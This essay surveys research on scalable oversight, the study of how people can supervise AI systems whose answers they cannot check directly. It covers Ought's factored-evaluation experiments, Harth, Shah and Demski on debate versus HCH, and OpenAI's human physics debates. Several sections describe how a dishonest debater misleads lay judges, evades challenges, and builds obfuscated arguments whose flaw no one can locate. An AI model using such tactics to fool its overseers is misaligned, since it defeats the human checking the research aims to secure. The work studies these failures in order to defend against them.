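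### People who see only a piece

No AI is needed to test whether people can decompose tasks. The non-profit Ought began by asking people to break up a task, hand out the parts, and assemble the results. According to its *What we do and why* (2019), any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. The researchers could shrink the tree by letting experts answer for whole branches and letting an adversary choose which branch to expand, but that was close to judging finished answers instead of producing them. From March 2019 they worked on judging finished answers.

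In their main game, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide between two answers about a longer text, such as a review of a music album. Two experts had read the whole text. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a new judge chose between the experts' answers. Neither expert could misquote the text. So the decomposition came from judges who had little information, and one of the experts answering them was trying to mislead them.

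Ought had expected good ways of asking questions to emerge as participants played to win, but they mostly didn't. Participants and employees both found it hard to think of good strategies, and many of the ones they found only worked for music reviews or the rules of this game. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested asking the experts which procedure the judge should use and then following it. This lets the experts choose the decomposition, much as debate does.

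These trees also grew too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer to the top-level question. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path to explore and defer to each other on the rest of the tree. Ought thus arrived at debate's rule of following a single path because exploring whole trees took people too much work.

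Ought also tried replacing the human questioner with GPT-2, an early large language model, trained to imitate how people had broken up estimation questions, such as how many cells a certain frog has. The model's steps matched theirs 15% of the time. This was a weak start, though some of the other steps may also have been good.

### Judging a film review one step at a time

Ought (2020) then narrowed the question by having its employees build the decompositions in advance, so that participants only had to judge them. In each trial, an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, each backed by quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

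Each participant saw one step and nothing else of the argument or the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 reviews, with 24 true claims and 25 false ones. The full arguments averaged 4.2 steps. There were also shorter versions, in which quotes supported the main claim directly, and bare claims with no support. Ought collected 2,722 judgements.

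People who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. This was under the best settings that kept it from accepting false claims too often. With the shorter arguments it was right 65% of the time, and Ought couldn't tell whether the extra layer had helped.

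These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. The two settings that mattered were how to combine several people's estimates for a step and how high the combined estimate had to be. The best rule for the full arguments took almost the lowest estimate anyone had given for each step and rejected the claim if that estimate was 23% or less for any step, so in effect the most sceptical judge decided. Under three other settings, accuracy was between 55% and 67%. Participants disagreed widely over the same step and tended to believe what they read. Even when the claim was false, the average estimate was above 50% for most steps.

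Accepting 10 of 24 true claims is about what one would expect if people independently passed each sound step 81% of the time and an argument had 4.2 steps. With one more layer, in which each claim has three subclaims, an argument would have 13 steps, and the chance of all of them passing would be only about 6%. Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, and they might if the individual steps became easier or more people judged each one. Otherwise, a rule that requires every step to pass will reject nearly every long true argument.

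Following a single path doesn't remove this difficulty. A debate judge would look at one step instead of 13, but the opponent picks it, and if the opponent knows how the judge thinks, they can pick the sound step that the judge is most likely to reject. The honest side can at least explain the step to the judge, whereas Ought's participants never heard such explanations.

Ought examined the mistakes made under one set of rules, where the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For 8 of the 9 false claims, participants overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but no short quote made that clear. Sometimes a slightly longer quote would have been enough to reveal the mistake,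 while in other cases the clues were spread over a review of 5,000 characters.

Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its reception and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. The error was in the inference from the subclaims to the claim, and the second expert couldn't say so because they could only reply with quotes. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims of their own.

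The 12 rejected true claims show a different limit. In half of them, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. One review described a woman's bad week, with a racist in the nursing home, a smoking pickup truck in traffic, and a stranger who gave away the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole gives a favorable impression of the film, but no single sentence reveals much about its quality, and a few short quotes couldn't convey that impression. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims or chose the quotes also contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections.

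Ought warned against generalising much beyond these reviews. Its employees wrote the claims with two-layer arguments in mind and knew what the experiment was for, and the instructions to participants changed along the way. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether people can find a decomposition, because trained staff who had read the whole review supplied every one. It tested whether others could recognise a good decomposition one step at a time, and they only sometimes could.

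Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Researchers later studied similar questions using large language models instead of human participants.

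## Finding a decomposition and checking one: the proof that there are infinitely many primes

Ought's participants only had to recognise a sound step that somebody else had found. In mathematics, finding a good step can be far harder than recognising one. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on amplification and debate, illustrated the difference with the proof that there are infinitely many primes. Debate works best in cases like this, where the proof is short and easy to check but hard to think of.

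### A question a student wouldn't ask

The proof goes back to Euclid. Multiplying together any finite set of primes and adding 1 gives a number that none of them divides, because dividing by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so some prime outside the set must divide this number. Therefore, no finite set contains every prime. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, which is a new prime, while 2 and 7 give 15, whose prime divisors 3 and 5 are both new.

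As a decomposition tree, the proof looks like this:

- There are infinitely many primes.
  - A. For any finite set of primes, there is a prime outside the set.
    - A1. Multiply the primes in the set and add 1. No prime in the set divides the result.
    - A2. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor.
    - A3. A1 and A2 imply A.
  - B. A implies that there are infinitely many primes.

A debater who knows the proof starts with A. A student who doesn't know it might list the first hundred primes, measure the gaps between them, or look for a formula that always gives a prime. Nothing in the original question would lead the student to ask whether any finite set of primes can be used to find another prime. Harth compared the honest debater to a professor choosing the clearest way to demonstrate a known result, and the human in HCH to a student trying to work out what the result is.

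On some questions the professor and the student would split the problem the same way. Harth's example is 987 × 123, which almost anyone would split into 98,700, 19,740 and 2,961 and add up to 121,401. Counting primes by halving the range is similar. Debate can gain from its choice of decomposition only on questions where the useful split is hard to see in advance.

### Ideal Debate

To compare debate with HCH, Harth defined Ideal Debate, an idealised version in which the judge is human and both debaters are as capable as possible.

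1. Alice answers the question and explains her answer. An explanation of a statement s is a list of statements s₁, …, sₙ plus one more, sₙ₊₁, which asserts that s₁ to sₙ imply s.
2. Bob points to any statement in the explanation, including sₙ₊₁.
3. Alice either explains that statement in the same way, in which case Bob points again, or ends the debate. She has to end it after finitely many steps.
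4. The judge tries to verify the statement Bob pointed to last. If the judge succeeds, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins, even if the judge is 80% sure that the statement is true.

Because the list includes sₙ₊₁, anyone who disputes s has to dispute something on it. Ought's experiment lacked this feature, so nobody could challenge the faulty inference about the film banned in China. In Ideal Debate, Bob would point to that inference and Alice would have to defend it.

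Harth gave each statement a difficulty, meaning how hard it is for this particular judge to verify. Statement A is easy to understand but hard to verify without the proof. The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of its last statement, since that is the only one the judge has to verify.

Suppose the judge can verify anything up to difficulty 50, and the proof's leaves have difficulties of 30 (A1), 45 (A2), 25 (A3) and 20 (B). Bob does best by leading the judge to A2, the hardest leaf, but the judge can still verify it, so Alice wins. If she had used an argument with leaves of difficulty 5, 5 and 60, Bob would have led the judge to the hardest one and won, even though the leaves are easier on average. Alice therefore looks for the tree whose hardest leaf is as easy as possible.

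Harth also split the proof of a university linear algebra exercise into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can check with school algebra without knowing what λ stands for. Only two of the claims need concepts from linear algebra. Bob would point to one of those two, and Alice would have to break it down further or explain the concepts well enough for the judge to follow.

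The last statement in a debate can be short and still hard to judge. A judge can't evaluate "No prime in the set divides the result" without knowing which set and which result, and a statement deep in a long argument may depend on many earlier ones. Harth expected good explanations to keep this context small. Ideal Debate also relies on the judge never rejecting a statement that should be easy enough to verify. Ought's participants often rejected sound steps, and in Ideal Debate a single such rejection would make an honest Alice lose.

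### One easy explanation among 10,000

Harth also built a toy model of the student's difficulty. A question has n possible explanations, each consisting of one statement and the claim that this statement implies the answer. In one explanation both parts have a difficulty of 1, but in all the others the statement has a difficulty of 10¹⁰⁰. A human in HCH can look at 100 explanations chosen at random and succeeds if at least one has a total difficulty of at most 100.

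With n = 10,000, the human finds the easy explanation 1% of the time. With a million explanations, the chance is 0.01%. Harth's point was that increasing n can make success as unlikely as one likes, while the difficulty of checking the right explanation stays at 2.

Alice always finds it, because Harth defined a maximally powerful debater as one that can search every explanation. The model therefore shows that a limited searcher can miss an easy explanation, but it gives no evidence that a trained debater would do better than the human. A debater that looked at only 100 random explanations would also find the easy one 1% of the time, and one that looked at 5,000 would find it half the time.

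Harth called his model of HCH's limits crude. Real people don't choose subquestions at random, and someone who has seen similar proofs would try the promising subquestions early. This improves the odds of success on familiar kinds of problems, but people would most want an AI's help on problems where they don't know which subquestions are promising.

### Strong and weak factored cognition

Factored cognition is the general idea that people can do difficult thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two versions of it in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*:

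- **Strong factored cognition.** For any question Q, a human can give the correct answer directly, or can split Q into subquestions and combine their answers into the correct answer to Q.
- **Weak factored cognition.** For any question Q with correct answer A, some decomposition tree arguing for A exists. A human can verify the answer at every leaf. At every other point in the tree, a human can verify the answer on the assumption that the subanswers are correct. In addition, a human who has correct subanswers never verifies an incorrect answer.

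Strong factored cognition requires the human to come up with A, while weak factored cognition only requires the human to be able to check A1, A2, A3 and B once somebody has written them down.

The last condition of the weak version rules out judges who can be led from true statements to a false conclusion. For example, there are 168 primes below 1,000, 135 in the next thousand and 127 in the one after that. If a judge accepted these figures as proof that the primes eventually run out, a dishonest debater could defend that claim with a tree whose leaves are all true, and an honest opponent who challenged any leaf would lose.

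Shah held that amplification relies on the strong version because its training signal comes from H's own decompositions. If H never thinks to ask about finite sets of primes, H may never produce a correct answer for X to imitate. Treating HCH as the standard for a good answer relies on the strong version for the same reason.

Debate relies on the weak version because an honest debater can present the tree to the judge. At each point, Alice states the subquestions and their answers and claims that her answer follows from them. At a leaf, she tells the judge to check it. Shah's argument that honesty wins takes only a few steps:

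1. By weak factored cognition, a finite tree exists for Alice's correct answer.
2. Bob has to dispute one of her subanswers or concede.
3. Each dispute moves the debate one level closer to a leaf.
4. If Bob never concedes, the debate reaches a leaf, and the judge verifies Alice's answer.

Alice always wins this way, so she can't do better with any other strategy. If both debaters have to answer at the same time, a similar argument gives an honest debater at least an even chance, which is the best either can guarantee in a symmetric game.

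This argument assumes the debate can go on as long as necessary. If it has to stop after N rounds, the argument requires every question to have a tree of depth N or less, which Shah thought was presumably false. The tree for the proof that there are infinitely many primes has a depth of two. If a question's shallowest tree has 25 levels and the debate stops after 20 rounds, weak factored cognition may hold without helping the honest side.

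Shah also said that debate can "get away" with the weak version by assuming less about the human and more about the AI. The debaters have to be powerful enough to find the whole tree, which he treated as equivalent to training finding the game's only equilibrium. Debate's assumptions aren't obviously weaker overall. Amplification could succeed on a question that people know how to split while badly trained debaters fail on it, and debaters could find Euclid's argument for a judge who would never have thought of it. People debating physics questions have already given reason to doubt the assumption about debaters.

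Harth drew nearly the same distinction. His condition for Ideal Debate is that every correct answer has a tree with verifiable leaves. His condition for HCH is that HCH returns the correct answer, which also requires finding the tree. He concluded that it makes no sense to speak of a single "factored cognition hypothesis" for both schemes.

### Whether a large enough HCH could search every tree

Shah raised an objection to his own distinction between weak and strong factored cognition. If a good tree exists and a human can recognise it, HCH could search all possible trees until it finds one, so the weak version would imply the strong one. He wrote that whether one accepts this depends on how one thinks about computational budgets.

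In the toy model, the human can look at only 100 of the 10,000 explanations, which gives a 1% chance of success. If the human also asks 100 copies to look at 100 different explanations each, together they cover all 10,000 and the chance rises to 100%. Another layer of copies covers a million explanations. The gap between HCH and debate disappears as long as the human can divide up the search and each copy can recognise the right explanation on sight.

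HCH has far less to search if a copy can recognise a good step on sight. Suppose a proof needs three steps in sequence, and each has 10,000 candidates, of which one is good. If a copy can tell immediately that a step is good, HCH has to check at most 30,000 candidates. If nobody can tell until all three steps are in place, there are 10,000³ combinations, or a trillion. Statement A is true, but a student who can't yet prove it has no clear sign that it is the right step to take.

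Harth excluded this kind of brute force, arguing that no trained model could imitate it because exhaustive search often has no shortcut. Harth also thought that a decomposition should reduce the complexity a person faces, while a search over all decompositions replaces a hard question with a huge number of attempts at it.

Shah wasn't convinced when he reviewed Harth's argument. Amplification aims to approximate a massive tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people in it. A tree in which every person consults two copies reaches that size at a depth of 99, so perfect imitation would reach it in 99 rounds of training. Shah guessed that imperfect imitation might multiply this by 100, to only about 10,000 rounds. He didn't expect reasoning on that scale to look like anything one person does, and thought the scale would make approaches closer to brute force much more feasible.

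Even 10³⁰ people can't find every useful subquestion by trying all possible strings of words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they could cover the 10²⁸ strings of seven words. But "Does every finite set of primes leave out some prime?" has ten words, and there are 10⁴⁰ strings of that length. If somebody first cuts the vocabulary to 1,000 words that are useful in number theory, there are 10³⁰ ten-word strings, about as many as there are people in the whole tree. So the search depends on people already having some idea of where to look.

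The debaters still have to find the tree, and a trained debater can't run an exhaustive search internally any more than a trained amplification model can. Harth described debate in the limit as amplification plus a "decomposition oracle", which supplies the right split for every question, but that description doesn't explain where the oracle comes from.

Harth had another reason to doubt that HCH would find good decompositions. He compared a copy in HCH, who has perhaps an hour, with one person who can think about a problem for a hundred years. Both ask themselves subquestions, but people often think of a good subquestion only after answering several poor ones, and the person with a hundred years can go back and forth between asking and answering millions of times.

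He modelled this by supposing that each answered subquestion increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so that understanding after t subquestions is (1 + c)ᵗ. For example, c might be 10% for the copy in HCH, who gets good answers from other copies, and 0.01% for the lone thinker, who gets only a few seconds on each subquestion. If the copy asks 60 subquestions in an hour, their understanding grows by a factor of about 300. The lone thinker needs about 57,000 subquestions to get that far, which takes around 80 hours at five seconds each, but can then continue for decades, whereas the copy has only the hour.

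The copy could ask others which subquestion to ask next. Harth thought this wouldn't help much, because choosing the right subquestions is about as hard as solving the problem. Whatever the others learn also has to fit into a written answer, so an insight they didn't realise was important may never reach the person who needs it. He predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not manage to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who didn't know the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Shah agreed that a small number of people probably couldn't do it without additional tricks, but he thought this was little evidence about trees of 10³⁰.

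These objections mostly don't apply to debate, because the debaters can start with the best subquestions. Harth allowed one exception, which is that a judge still has limited time to learn unfamiliar concepts. He was about 60% confident that Ideal Debate would work.

### Refutations instead of trees

Demski proposed a different basis for debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He was unsure whether HCH is the right standard for a good answer and whether debate approximates it. His argument starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that whenever an outcome violates a person's values, somebody could explain to that person why it is bad. Demski called an explanation that defeats a proposal in this way a "defeater".

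A person with a trustworthy source of defeaters could reject bad proposals without being able to judge them unaided. However, an AI trained to find defeaters might invent clever objections to good proposals. Demski therefore also assumed that every bad argument has a defeater, including bad objections and bad replies to objections. If so, the debaters only need to be able to show what is wrong with the wrong answers, and don't need a tree that proves the right one.

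In his version of the game, the judge rates each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A player who appears to defeat the previous statement gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. His example begins with somebody who has found a $100 bill:

1. Alice suggests buying a kitten.
2. Bob objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2.
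3. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge is convinced again, so Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2.
4. Bob concedes.

Both players finish on −1. Bob would have done better to concede at the start, as Demski wanted a player with only bad objections to do.

He chose the larger penalty because a losing player might otherwise keep lying in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each statement, and an honest opponent always refutes a lie if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, a convincing lie gains 1 point and loses it again 90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1. With a penalty of 2, it loses 0.8 on average.

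Shah pointed out that the same penalty can lead the honest player to concede. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob gains 1 by refuting it but loses 2 if she then answers him with another convincing lie. If she can do this more than half the time, Bob does better to concede and leave the first lie unrefuted. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and eventually acknowledged that his scoring rule helps only under strange assumptions.

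The PSPACE result assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, but Demski's judge makes some. He imagined a judge who approves any travelling salesman route the AI calls "democratic" without adding up the distances. In his version, further rounds of debate are meant to correct such mistakes, so he expected it to handle only answers that a person could check directly if nobody misled them. He suggested extending it in stages, by training debaters until their statements are reliable and then letting the judge consult them in harder debates. This would reintroduce amplification, with debate producing the subanswers.

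Other commenters on the essay questioned whether bad arguments always have usable refutations. One observed that Demski needs more than Armstrong's hypothesis, because somebody has to be able to describe the flaw simply and the judge also has to see that the description fits the argument. Another thought that explaining why a misleading argument is wrong often takes longer than making it. A third imagined a debate that starts with a 10-minute speech and doubles the length of each speech after that, so the tenth would last about 85 hours.

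### Whether refutations bring the tree back

Shah argued that Demski's assumption implies weak factored cognition, so that it was no real alternative. He built a decomposition tree out of the debate itself. For the kitten, it runs as follows:

- Should this person buy a kitten? Yes.
  - What is the best objection? They may have to move.
  - If that objection stands, does it defeat the suggestion? Yes.
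  - Does the objection stand? No.
    - What is the best reply to it? A friend would take the kitten.
    - If that reply stands, does it defeat the objection? Yes.
    - Does the reply stand? Yes, and the tree continues in the same way until a player concedes.

The human can check whether an objection would defeat a suggestion, but has to trust that it is the best objection available, because debaters playing perfectly would have found any better one. Shah also needed the chain of objections and replies to end, since otherwise the tree is infinite and honesty is only one of several equilibria.

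Demski replied that weak factored cognition requires leaves that a human can verify, but whether an objection is the best one depends on how perfect debaters would play, which is very hard to compute. Shah then restated his claim with a special kind of leaf that counts as verified automatically. Demski found this partly reasonable, since a person with a perfectly trained debate system can in effect check such leaves, but it was no longer Shah's original assumption.

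Demski's other objection was that a correct answer may have no convincing argument for it. Suppose Plato had fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no surviving evidence shows this. "Fish" is correct, but no tree of objections and concessions could establish it. Weak factored cognition, as Shah had stated it, covers every question with a correct answer, so it can't follow from an assumption only about how bad arguments fail.

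Shah answered that by "correct" he meant the answer people would want an AI to give, given everything the AI knows, which in Plato's case is that nobody can tell. Later he said that he had really been using the word for an answer that can be justified by arguments that eventually have no defeaters. With that definition, his tree works almost by construction. Demski argued that this has little to do with factored cognition, because HCH might be able to answer some very large computational questions that his own version of debate could not. Shah accepted this, and Demski later added a summary to the exchange that includes Shah's concession that the assumption about defeaters doesn't seem to imply weak factored cognition.

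So Demski's route remains separate, but Shah pointed out that it requires some good arguments to have no convincing refutation. If every argument, good or bad, can be refuted to the judge's satisfaction, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from lying, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski thought it safest to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, so he hoped that dishonest replies would be harder to find during training. He said that spelling this out had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate, because it is hard to become confident of such a claim about training.

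The exchange also exposed a gap in Shah's argument that honesty wins, which assumed that Bob must dispute one of Alice's subanswers. Demski described a debate over 2 + 2 in which Alice splits the sum into parts and Bob, instead of disputing any of them, argues that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob says that her tree may be too large to search and that his own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere. If the debate follows his argument, he can keep splitting it the same way and never reach a leaf.

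Shah preferred rules under which each side has to attack the other's argument. Demski answered that a dishonest debater could still steer the debate towards their own argument under these rules. Shah proposed exploring both arguments in parallel, which takes twice the work. That prevents the manoeuvre, provided the honest debater can find the faulty step in Bob's argument.

### Arguments that go in a circle

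An argument can also fail to reach a leaf because it is circular. In another exchange, Shah gave an example in a version of HCH where a budget limits how many more people each person can consult.

1. The first person gets the question "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a copy "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The copy asks another copy "What is 100 + 100?"
3. The last copy has no budget left and answers 150.
4. Everyone above passes 150 back up.

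Each split is valid, since 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 are equal. No copy notices the circle, because each sees only its own question. A larger budget makes the circle longer without changing the answer. Amplification that trains on one level at a time could have the same problem. If X answers 150 to both questions, the answers will agree whenever H checks one by asking the other question.

The circle can't arise if every subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. The puzzles Christiano and colleagues used have this property, because six bells are fewer than thirteen. Shah worried that for most questions nobody can say in general which of two is simpler. "Is this policy fair?" might lead to "Would the people affected accept it?" and then back to "Is it fair to them?"

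Shah thought debate was probably better protected, though he was "pretty unsure" and said he had barely thought about it. In debate, the judge sees the whole path, whereas HCH divides it among people who can't see each other's questions. So if Alice supports a claim with something that depends on the same claim, Bob can point this out to the judge. This advantage doesn't depend on who found the decomposition.

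It fails if the circular argument is longer than the debate. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a stalemate rather than a win for the circular side. He also hoped that short debates could settle most important questions, and that a debater could win by saying early that the question can't be decided in the time available. The person he was discussing this with wasn't reassured. They thought that circular arguments might break the link between debate and HCH, while amplification might still plausibly approximate HCH. Shah agreed that having HCH as a known target was a point in amplification's favour.

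Another participant proposed that debaters give up some of their score each time they go deeper into a claim, and that the judge trust only claims on which both sides agree. If Bob disputes a true claim of Alice's, she gives up score to go deeper until she reaches a leaf that the judge can verify, and she wins. If Bob makes a claim that rests on circular reasoning, Alice states a different answer and gives up nothing. Bob can give up score to go deeper, but he never reaches a leaf and loses. If he doesn't go deeper, the judge ignores his claim. The same happens with an endless argument that never repeats itself.

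Under this rule, an unsupported answer loses to one with a finite tree and draws with another unsupported one. A true answer whose tree is too deep for the debate also gets no credit, since its defender runs out of rounds before reaching a leaf. A commenter on Demski's essay, who had helped write a set of debate rules, suggested a way to remove the depth limit. Each debater would commit to a complete tree at the start, and the opponent could point straight to that tree's weakest part. The commenter warned that for very large trees this works only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

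## Physics questions debated by people: the obfuscated arguments problem

The case for debate assumes that an honest debater can find the faulty step in a false argument. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by having people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. The first debates failed for reasons the researchers thought they could fix by changing the rules, but one problem remained. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was.

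### Experts, laypeople and an ice cube

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, starts from a physicist whose pay depends on how good their answers look to a layperson. This physicist has an incentive to be lazy and wrong, and so would a model with superhuman knowledge of physics if people rewarded it the same way. The team looked for rules under which lay judges would reliably reward the expert who was right, because developers could then train models under the same rules.

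Barnes gave Filan a practical reason for studying debate rather than HCH. Acting out an HCH tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people, because no participant is allowed to know what the others know. A debate over the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills almost exactly the space the cube took up below the surface.

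The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument and little calculation. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. A question about slinky toys caused trouble because nobody on the team could explain the behavior they saw in videos, and they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that something has been seen to happen.

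### Making the debaters commit

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The dishonest debater could usually evade the opponent's challenges. When asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied, one dishonest debater pretended not to know what that meant and asked the opponent a new question. Even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters didn't reliably find the right answer.

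Barnes and colleagues therefore split the debate into rounds:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both write an argument at the same time, made of two to four smaller claims. Each has 250 characters in all.
3. Both write objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
4. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument.
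5. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round.
6. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

Who picks the objection in step 5 matters a lot. The team first left this to the dishonest debater, to see whether the honest debater could win under the worst conditions. Picking at random between the two debaters' choices let a dishonest debater return to the same question whenever their turn came up, so the debate might never end.

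By December 2020 a debater had to give up a small part of their score to make the choice, similar to a rule in one proposal against circular arguments. If only one debater was willing, that debater chose. If both were, one was picked at random, and if neither was, the debate ended. A debater who exposed a mistake gained more than they had given up to make their choices, while one who attacked a sound argument lost points without finding a mistake.

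Barnes and Christiano list several other weaknesses and the rules they adopted against them:

| Weakness | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Every claim in an argument is right, but together they mislead | A debater can make the next round about which answer the claims support |
| It isn't clear what it means for a claim to be true | The judge picks the better of two answers to a question |
| A debater wins by claiming more certainty than the evidence supports | Debaters state probabilities and earn points for accuracy |
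| The wording of the physics question is unclear | A third person, who sees neither the debate nor the answer, explains the wording |

Barnes and Christiano scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98% likely, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. The overconfident debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one 98% of the time and 5.3 points less the other 2% of the time, which is a loss on average. If the judge instead picked whoever was closer, the overconfident debater would win 98% of the time.

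Workers from the online platform Positly often judged debates badly, apparently because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The researchers wrote a short test and accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but couldn't answer the debate question themselves.

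### Questions to an earlier copy

Short statements are often ambiguous. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. More ice does end up below the waterline, but the water level depends on how much water the ice and air displace together, which does not change.

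If Bob attacks the claim that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he attacks the step from there to the water spilling over, she says she meant the ice and the air. Bob can try to explain the switch to the judge in 250 characters, but this often didn't work.

The remedy, called cross-examination, is to save a copy of a debater each time they make a statement. Bob can later ask Alice's copy, in up to 200 characters, whether "the iceberg" included the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob means to attack, so it can't choose the meaning that helps Alice. If it always says "the ice alone", Bob attacks the last step. If it always says "ice and air", he attacks the claim about displacement. If its answers vary, he asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

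Because nobody can save a copy of a person, the researchers let debaters go back to an earlier round when an answer surprised the opponent. They also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

### The water pipes

None of these rules helps a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Barnes ran into this in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure and so a longer jet. When playing the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was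 wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

The perpetual motion argument might have convinced the judge by itself. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because debate is supposed to spare the judge from weighing large arguments against each other. They expected a method that depends on one very small claim to work better in fields the judge doesn't understand.

A year later Barnes and Christiano had built such arguments deliberately, for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the method worked on every physics question they had been studying. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion that contains a flaw neither debater can locate. Their method for constructing one is roughly this:

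1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim says enough that, if it is false and the judge accepts it anyway, you can use it to support your answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. Defend each of these in the same way.

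After many repetitions, the debate has either reached a claim that happens to be true, which is easy to defend, or let the dishonest debater assume so many false things that the rest follows easily. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is, and is better off not knowing, because in a machine debate the opponent might be able to tell if it knew.

### Ten levels and one false leaf

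Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can count the flaws. In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Suppose both debaters know F is false, and Alice has to defend it.

She picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and that A implies F. If A is true, the implication is false because F is false. Otherwise, the implication is true and A is the false claim. So exactly one of her two claims is false, and Bob can't tell which.

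If Bob attacks A, she picks another 50% statement, B, and makes two claims that together give A. One is "B implies A" and the other is "(B implies A) implies A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one it is depends on B. She defends "A implies F" in the same way, with a statement C. This gives four leaves:

| Is A true? | What else matters | The one false leaf |
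| --- | --- | --- |
| No | B is true | B implies A |
| No | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| Yes | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each row has a 25% chance of being the actual one. Alice could have defended A more simply by claiming B and "B implies A", but if A were true and B false, she would have supported a true claim with a false one and given Bob a second flaw to find. Her version breaks true claims down only into other true claims.

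Each further level doubles the number of leaves, so k levels give 2ᵏ leaves, one of which is still false. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves. Alice doesn't have to write them all out, because she only has to split the claims that Bob attacks.

Bob is certain that F is false, but he can say only that each leaf has about a 0.1% chance of being false. After one choice, he is only 50% sure that the claim he is attacking is false, and after five choices he is about 3% sure. After ten, when the judge looks at a leaf, Bob himself thinks that Alice is almost certainly right about it.

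Following a path is no better than checking a leaf at random, as when Bob guessed where the extra prime was, and Alice loses about one debate in 1,024. The rule that deducts points from debaters for choosing the next claim now works against the honest side. If each choice deducts one point, Bob loses ten points per debate and finds the flaw one time in 1,024, so he would need a prize of 10,240 points to break even.

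The debaters' rules let Bob describe his position accurately. He can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, "A implies F" has no chance of being true. This stops Alice from treating the two claims as unrelated, but Bob still doesn't know which one to attack.

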